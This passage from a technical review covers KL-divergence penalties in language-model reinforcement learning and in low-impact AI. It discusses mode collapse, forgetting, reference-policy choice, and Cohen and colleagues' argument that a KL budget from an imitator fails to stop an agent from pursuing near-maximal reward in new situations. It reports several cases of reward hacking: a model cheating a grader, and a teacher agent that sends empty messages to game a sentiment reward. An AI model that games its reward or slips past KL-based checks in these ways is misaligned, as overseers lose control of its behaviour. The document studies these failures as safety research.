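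Several groups have therefore tried other divergences. Researchers working on language models call KL(π||π₀) the reverse KL and KL(π₀||π) the forward KL. The forward KL grows without limit as the trained model's probability of an output the base model produces approaches zero, so it should preserve variety better. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), pass@k declined both without a penalty and with a reverse KL penalty. A forward KL penalty preserved several styles of solution, in effect by continuing to train the model on the base model's answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes a related approach, approximating a forward KL from the target distribution within each group of sampled answers.

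Swapping the arguments of the KL penalty only partly prevents the model from concentrating on one strategy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that if one strategy has a reward at least Δ higher than every other and a base probability of p, a forward penalty with weight λ leaves all the others with a combined probability of at most λ(1 − p)/Δ. With p = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, that is at most half a percent. A reverse penalty would leave them with about e^−100, so the forward penalty preserves far more variety, but the model still uses one strategy at least 99.5 percent of the time. In mathematics, the extra variety may not help. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results with the reverse KL, probably because the forward KL kept the model's choices too random.

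How much correctness is lost for variety under a KL penalty depends heavily on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters, and compared them with a method that rehearses correct solutions found during training. On a task called PantryPlan, a coefficient of 0.3 gave more variety than rehearsal (0.93 against 0.56) and a slightly higher pass@8 (0.83 against 0.80). On a task called MathIR, the same coefficient gave a little more variety, but its pass@8 was 0.21, against 0.82 for rehearsal. The untrained model already scored 0.91 for variety on PantryPlan, so staying close to it was worthwhile.

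### Forgetting

Divergence from the base model predicts one kind of damage well, the loss of earlier abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. When both reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning had preserved far more of the model's earlier abilities. The KL divergence between the tuned model and the base model, measured on the new task, determined how much the model forgot. A developer can therefore get some warning of forgetting without testing every old ability.

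Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends towards the solution closest to the base model among the many that solve the task, whereas supervised training can end up arbitrarily far away. This bias comes from improving answers that the model itself has written, and doesn't require a KL penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) similarly concludes that protection against forgetting comes from training on the model's own current outputs, not from other features of the algorithm such as KL regularisation. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model generated the examples itself and they were refreshed at every pass through the data.

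A small divergence is associated with little forgetting, but an explicit penalty doesn't reliably keep the divergence small, and there are other ways to do so. In *The Choice of Divergence*, models trained with a reverse-KL penalty still forgot, and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem than models trained with no penalty.

### What developers disclose

Evidence about current practice comes mostly from academic groups and from developers who publish their methods. DAPO was a response to OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1, which had concealed key details of training. DeepSeek has since published the full objective for V3.2, including the corrected penalty, and says that the penalty's strength varies by domain. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says only that the settings for its specialist models are close to those of earlier work. It replaces the final stage of mixed reinforcement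 learning with on-policy distillation, in which a model generates text and learns from the probabilities a teacher assigns to that text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a standard procedure and credits essentially all of its gains to better data and training environments.

It is much harder to know whether, and how strongly, the largest closed developers now penalise divergence. OpenAI researchers described the penalty's role in detail in 2022, but for models that are now several generations old.

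### Limit or stabiliser?

The coefficients are good evidence of the penalty's purpose. Making a one-in-a-million answer certain takes a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. The table gives the penalty for that divergence at several published coefficients, for comparison with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

| Coefficient λ | Source | Penalty for 13.8 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | 0.0014 |
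| 0.005 | *GUI-Libra*, 7-billion-parameter models | 0.069 |
| 0.3 | *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, highest value tested | 4.1 |

At the two lower coefficients, the full reward for an exploit outweighs the penalty, however unlikely the exploit was under the base model. GRPO can weaken the penalty further relative to the reward, because it divides rewards by their spread within the group. If one answer in 16 succeeds, its reward is rescaled to 3.9. A coefficient of 0.3 would deter the exploit at a reward of 1, but on MathIR that setting also prevented most of the learning.

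In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on programming tasks without regularisation learned to cheat the grader, and did so in up to 49.8 percent of cases when tested with its training prompt. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the usual defence against reward hacking, and reports better results from a method that steers training towards solutions where small changes to the weights have less effect.

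There is better evidence that the penalty works as a stabiliser. This would explain the cases where a tiny coefficient prevented collapse, which would be puzzling if the penalty worked by outweighing the reward for bad answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 lists its corrected KL estimator among the measures that keep large training runs stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's errors increased over training on tasks with sparse rewards unless it had a KL penalty. That penalty was measured from the recent model that had generated the samples, so it can steady the updates but can't anchor a model to its original behaviour.

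Developers can still use the divergence as a warning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs that look successful because reward keeps rising, while the divergence from the base model climbs without limit and scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends using a coefficient of at least 0.001 and stopping earlier. At 0.001, the penalty for making a one-in-a-million answer certain is only 0.014, so protection depends mostly on someone watching the held-out tests and ending the run.

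## Choosing the reference behaviour

Developers usually measure a language model's divergence from its base model because the base model is already available and they can use it without first showing that it behaves well. But the effect of any bound on KL divergence depends on how the default behaves. A small divergence keeps the agent's probability of an event A near its default probability p(A), whether A is a disaster that the default almost never causes or one that it almost always causes.

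Suppose an AI system has to drive a car along a winding road for one minute and could take a short cut through a playground. The table gives invented probabilities for two events under four possible defaults. For each event A, it also gives ln(1/p(A)), the minimum relative entropy from the default needed to make A certain.

| Default | Chance of staying on the road | Nats to make it certain | Chance of crossing the playground | Nats to make it certain |
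|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1 in a million | 13.8 |
| No steering | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in a million | 13.8 |
| Human driver | 99.99% | 0.0001 | never | infinite |
| Imitation of the human | 99.9% | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |

With random steering as the default, driving safely requires as much KL divergence as driving across the playground. With no steering as the default, an agent limited to 1 nat of divergence would leave the road at least 78 percent of the time, because staying on the road is rare under that default and the inequality that limits the probability of rare accidents applies to any rare event. With human driving as the default, safe driving requires almost no divergence, and crossing the playground is ruled out because it would require infinite divergence. With the imitation as the default, safe driving requires almost as little, but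 the divergence required to cross the playground is finite.

### Random action

Todorov usually uses a random walk as the default, which suits problems such as finding paths between internet routers, where no move does any harm. In most other tasks, an agent limited to a small divergence from random action can only behave almost randomly, so it cannot do anything organised.

Mixtral, an open language model, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,000. Under a uniform default, fixing any particular token gives a KL divergence of ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. Fixing a particular answer of 100 tokens gives 1,037 nats, whether it is a recipe for soup or for a poison. A limit of 10 nats is too small to fix even one token, while a limit that allows a particular useful answer also allows any harmful answer of the same length.

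Random choice makes a better default when someone has already checked the list of options. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe what they call a "probability pump", in which an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks in place of a random selector. Always recommending the best stock gives a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the random default, but the AI can only give advice that the random selector might have given.

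### Doing nothing

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a powerful AI to pursue a modest goal without otherwise changing the world much. Their default is the world in which the AI is never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine a start signal sent through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI maximises its ordinary utility minus a penalty for how much the future differs depending on whether the signal arrives.

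"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" compares a world where the AI is turned on with one where it stays off. The paper rejects KL divergence as the penalty because the AI is certainly on in one world and certainly off in the other, which makes the divergence infinite whatever the AI does. One alternative it proposes is to compare only selected features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, and to use millions or billions of them. The penalty is then the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values of these features.

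Relative entropy can be finite over such features too, provided that every combination the AI might bring about was possible without the AI. It also avoids a weakness of the largest difference, which can be tiny even between two futures with nothing in common, because with so many features each combination can be extremely improbable.

Comparing probabilities also helps with chaotic events. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, which happens to decide an election. They don't want to count that as a large impact, because any kind of minor effect could have swung such a close vote. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that discounting such effects gets harder as agents get better at prediction. A very capable agent can foresee detailed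 consequences of its ordinary actions, and a strong penalty then favours doing nothing.

A default that does nothing with certainty gives every other action zero probability, so the KL divergence from it is infinite for any agent that might act, even when we compare actions instead of worlds. Inaction can therefore serve as the default only where noise could have produced the agent's effects by chance, as in Todorov's passive dynamics.

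Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three defaults in small grid worlds. Their penalties measured how far the agent had reduced its ability to reach other states or earn other rewards, not relative entropy, but the choice of default raises similar problems:

- **The starting state.** A sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent that has to keep the world as it was takes the dish off the belt, because eating sushi is irreversible.
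- **The world if the agent had never acted.** A vase on a belt will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an agent with this default collects the reward and then puts the vase back.
- **The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This default removes both incentives.

Krakovna and colleagues scaled performance so that 1 was ideal and 0 was the unwanted behaviour, and averaged it over 20 random seeds. In the sushi task, agents with two of the three kinds of penalty scored 0 when the penalties were measured from the starting state, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In the vase task, agents with several of the penalties measured from complete inaction scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

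Relative entropy over whole histories avoids both faults. Taking the sushi off the belt departs from the passive dynamics, so it adds to the penalty. Putting the vase back is a further departure and adds to the penalty too, because under the chain rule departures add up and never cancel. If the penalty compared only the state of the world at each moment, the agent would again have an incentive to put the vase back, because inaction would have left the vase broken.

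When the reference behaviour is doing nothing, the divergence cost also discourages an agent from preventing the side effects of its own actions. Lindner and colleagues discuss an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Closing the door adds to the divergence because it is another departure from doing nothing, but letting the vase fall adds nothing because the wind knocks it over without any further action by the agent.

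Inaction works worst as a default when the task needs continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent compared with that default gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that starting the comparison earlier may not help, because the car may already be moving when the AI takes over from a human driver. With relative entropy, the agent is also penalised for every turn of the wheel that keeps the car on the road. Following the road would be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

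Some of these difficulties arise from using the same default both to assign responsibility for side effects and to bound the probability of harm. According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the baseline should represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action. If doing nothing has bad outcomes, the agent didn't cause them, so they don't count as its side effects. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but a bound on the probability of harm requires a default under which harm is rare. The paper leaves the choice of default to future work.

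### A trusted human

A human driver steers, brakes and avoids playgrounds, so an agent can do all of this without departing from the human's policy. An agent kept to a small divergence can do anything the human often does, and can favour the human's better choices, but it can't do what the human would never do. Cohen and colleagues require only that the human avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear, not that the human be trustworthy in every respect.

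Limiting KL divergence from a human's policy protects less well against rare lapses, since even a modest KL budget lets an agent make them far more often than the human does. The human's policy also has to be defined in the situations the agent will face, and it isn't obvious what a person would do if asked to control a thousand cars at once.

A more practical problem is that nobody can write down the human policy. Calculating the divergence requires the human's probability for every action the agent might take, but recordings contain only the actions people took. A quantilizer's trusted distribution has the same problem. Developers therefore train a model to imitate people and use its probabilities instead.

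### Why closeness to an imitator is not enough

Let τ be the trusted human's policy, β the imitator's and π the agent's. Training the imitator makes KL(τ||β) small, and the budget makes KL(π||β) small. Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to show that KL(π||τ) can still be infinite.

Suppose the human (τ) has a coin that always lands tails, and the imitator (β) has one that lands heads 1 percent of the time. Then KL(τ||β) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If the agent (π) copies the imitator exactly, KL(π||β) is zero, but KL(π||τ) is infinite because the agent's coin sometimes lands heads and the human's never does. KL(π||τ) stays infinite as long as the imitator's chance of heads is above zero, and that chance can be small enough to bring KL(τ||β) below any positive bound.

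The order of the distributions explains the result. KL(τ||β) is an average over what the human does, so it barely increases when the imitator gives a little probability to actions the human doesn't take. An optimising agent looks for those actions if they have a high reward. With a KL budget of 1 nat, it could raise the probability of heads from 1 percent to 36 percent.

More data helps when the situation is familiar. An imitator with a uniform prior over a coin's bias gives heads a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n tails in a row. After a million tails, a policy that makes heads certain has a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats from the imitator, and every tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats. The imitator has no such data for a situation that the human has never faced.

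### The theorem about new situations

Cohen and colleagues study Solomonoff induction as an idealised imitator. It starts with every program that might be generating the human's actions and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations start with more weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observed action, and predicts the next action by averaging all the programs' predictions by weight.

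Write K(·) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Let U be the agent's utility function and E an event that has just happened for the first time. For any target value v below the best achievable expected utility, the theorem guarantees that some policy exceeds v and has a relative entropy from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, of at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K( v × probability of the history so far ) + d bits

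or 0.693Δ nats. (The printed theorem gives a looser bound, because it divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies.) The constant d is the length of the code for searching through plans, applying Bayes' rule and checking a few conditions. The third term appears because the search has to know when a plan is good enough, and one can adjust v to make that number simple.

The proof pairs each of the imitator's programs with a twin that behaves like the original until E happens and pursues U from then on. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits, so the twin's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data about the human before then can change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, programs that predict the human will start pursuing U therefore hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight. If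 an agent then pursues U, the imitator assigns at least that much probability to its behaviour, however long it continues.

This argument limits the likelihood ratio of every sequence of actions, as well as the average logarithm of that ratio. Capping the largest ratio, as a quantilizer does to get its guarantee, therefore also gives no protection if the cap is 2^Δ or higher.

The agent doesn't need to start in a new situation, because it can imitate the human and save its budget until one arises. A longer training record doesn't help much either, because the bound depends on the record only through the history term and through how complicated an event must be to count as new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching any later time step is a new event,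 and some later time step always has a short description, such as a huge power of ten. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

It is less clear how tight a budget must be to prevent this. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but the code for a planner would probably run to hundreds of bits or more in any ordinary programming language. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the policy's KL divergence would be at most 693 nats. Over a million actions, that is 0.0007 nats per action, so a per-step limit would barely restrict it. With that Δ, however, the theorem would not show that a total budget of 20 nats is too loose.

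The danger also depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward is a bad sign. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could secure maximal reward permanently by taking control of the process that assigns it. No one can run Solomonoff induction, but they defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that a failure in this model should worry people who build increasingly careful and open-minded systems.

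They don't blame relative entropy for the failure. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes, does worse even when the reference policy copies the human perfectly. Under a cap on this distance, only the actions that maximise the flawed utility become more likely. A cap of 0.1 would let an agent assign a 10 percent probability to an action the human never takes.

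### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of this behaviour in a real language model. Their agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B plays the student. A small model rates how positive each of the student's replies sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that rating as its reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens. They also use Mixtral as the default from which they measure the teacher's divergence.

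The researchers first tried the usual fixed KL penalty for each token. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. So they built a network that enforces a total KL budget for the conversation. One of its outputs sets the fraction of the remaining budget to use on the next token. They raised the budget gradually to 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training.

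The teacher learned to send empty messages, because these tend to get empty replies, which count as neutral and earn a reward of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, it used much of the budget early to establish this pattern. Mixtral itself then predicted more empty messages, so continuing the pattern added little KL divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the transcript. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change of spacing, and the teacher was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation empty.

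GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy closer to the base model.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total KL budget the same. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The divergence per token had fallen, but the behaviour was no closer to normal. They conclude that developers should think about total divergence.

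The evidence comes from only seven runs, three with 20 nats and four with 10, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little. The judge was a language model, and its judgments weren't checked against human ratings. The margins of error, about four percentage points for "better", are consistent with a sample of about 300 transcript pairs, so they probably reflect little of the variation between training runs.

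Cohen and colleagues also wanted to show that the agent's behaviour diverged more from that of real teachers than from Mixtral's. They argue that for a policy to be within 10 nats of the training data, its behaviour would have to appear in roughly one in 22,000 conversations there, and that repeated silence in reply to remarks like the student's must be rarer than that. This is plausible, but nobody counted how often such silence occurs, and Mixtral learned from many kinds of text rather than from a set of trusted teachers.

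The authors say the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. It shows an agent steering an imitator into a simple pattern, silence, with little KL divergence. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the result doesn't show that policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general. The base model and the training were both too weak for a direct test, and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event before changing its behaviour.

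### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that never gives an action more probability than the human does, an idea from earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. This pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the leading explanations of the human's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, instead of averaging over all possible explanations.

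Suppose three explanations remain, which give braking probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and swerving probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator assigns each action its lowest probability, 0.6 for braking and 0.1 for swerving. The remaining 0.3 measures how much the explanations disagree, and the imitator uses it as the probability of asking the human what to do.

To choose the set, one ranks the explanations by posterior weight. An explanation stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, α = 0.1 keeps only the top two, while α = 0.05 also keeps the third.

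If the true explanation is among those considered and has prior weight w, then choosing α below δw keeps it in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the pessimistic probability ν(a) of any action is at most the human's probability τ(a). Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

KL(π||ν) ≥ KL(π||τ)

Any agent within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the human. If the human would never do something, the imitator gives it probability zero, so an agent with a finite budget can't do it. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

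The guarantee requires human time. Early on, the leading explanations may differ on almost everything, and the imitator may assign so little probability to any action that the agent can't act within its budget. A human whose simplest description takes 1,000 bits has a prior weight of about 2^(−1,000), and α has to be smaller still, so the set of leading explanations can start out enormous. The earlier work proves that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over infinite time, so the probability tends to zero, though possibly slowly. If it fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

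Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, even approximately, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that separately trained models might stand in for the set of explanations, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models together cover every relevant explanation. Their 2025 conference paper still describes the remedy as a theoretical alternative.

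### The cost in capability

Even if an agent imitates humans perfectly, tying it to their behaviour may keep it from doing much more than they can. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another thought that people can judge results far beyond what they could achieve, so they could reward an AI for winning at chess or curing malaria even if many of the steps made no sense to them. A commenter who disagreed doubted that imitation is a more limited guide than reward, since past rewards don't always extend to new situations either.

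A KL budget does allow some improvement on human performance. If a strong chess player finds the best move half the time, always playing it uses 0.693 nats per move, or 27.7 nats over 40 moves, and would be far better than the player's usual game. But a move that the player would find one time in a million uses 13.8 nats, and no finite budget allows a move the player would never consider.

Limiting divergence also makes safety and capability hard to separate. Playing twenty best moves, each of which the human would have found half the time, adds as much divergence as making a single one-in-a-million action certain. A limit high enough to allow a long run of ordinary improvements therefore also allows one such action, and the divergence is the same whether that action is brilliant or disastrous. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach cannot reach the best possible performance, and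 aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent becomes useful may not be safe, because the agent may go from doing nothing to doing something dangerous in a single step. Exponential tilting can produce this kind of jump. If an action that the default behaviour takes one time in a million earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns nothing, the agent takes that action 2 percent of the time at λ = 0.1 and 99.8 percent at λ = 0.05.

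They also describe a way to get a large, intended effect from agents that each have a small one. Two AIs have to aim a laser at an asteroid, and each supplies one coordinate. Each is penalised only for what it changes in worlds where the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so supplying the right coordinate changes little there. When both AIs are on, the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it. The scheme fails if either AI can tell that the other is on. It also requires people to know in advance which large effect they want.

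Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested checking whether an agent's text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. The silent teacher would look odd in any summary. However, a summary can't have a larger relative entropy than the full text if both are measured from the same imitator, so this would help only if the summaries came with a more accurate default. The commenter recognised that a penalty measured from the true human policy should already cover every scale.

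Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead use the agent's own uncertainty to make it cautious. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L, a large loss, is also possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids new schemes that could plausibly lead to that loss. For example, with L = 1,000, an agent that expects 0.9 from its usual behaviour would reject a new scheme that otherwise yields 1 if it saw more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of the loss. In this design, the open-mindedness that makes a Bayesian imitator easy to exploit discourages the agent from trying something new. When the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a safe mentor takes over.

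Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor tends to zero, although it consults mentors less and less often. They also prove that the agent's own optimising policy never triggers an event with a sufficiently simple description before a mentor has triggered it. This result addresses such events directly, without a KL budget. But it doesn't cover harms that take a long description, or kinds of event that a mentor has already caused once. Matching the best mentor is also a lower standard than the superhuman performance the LessWrong readers had in mind.
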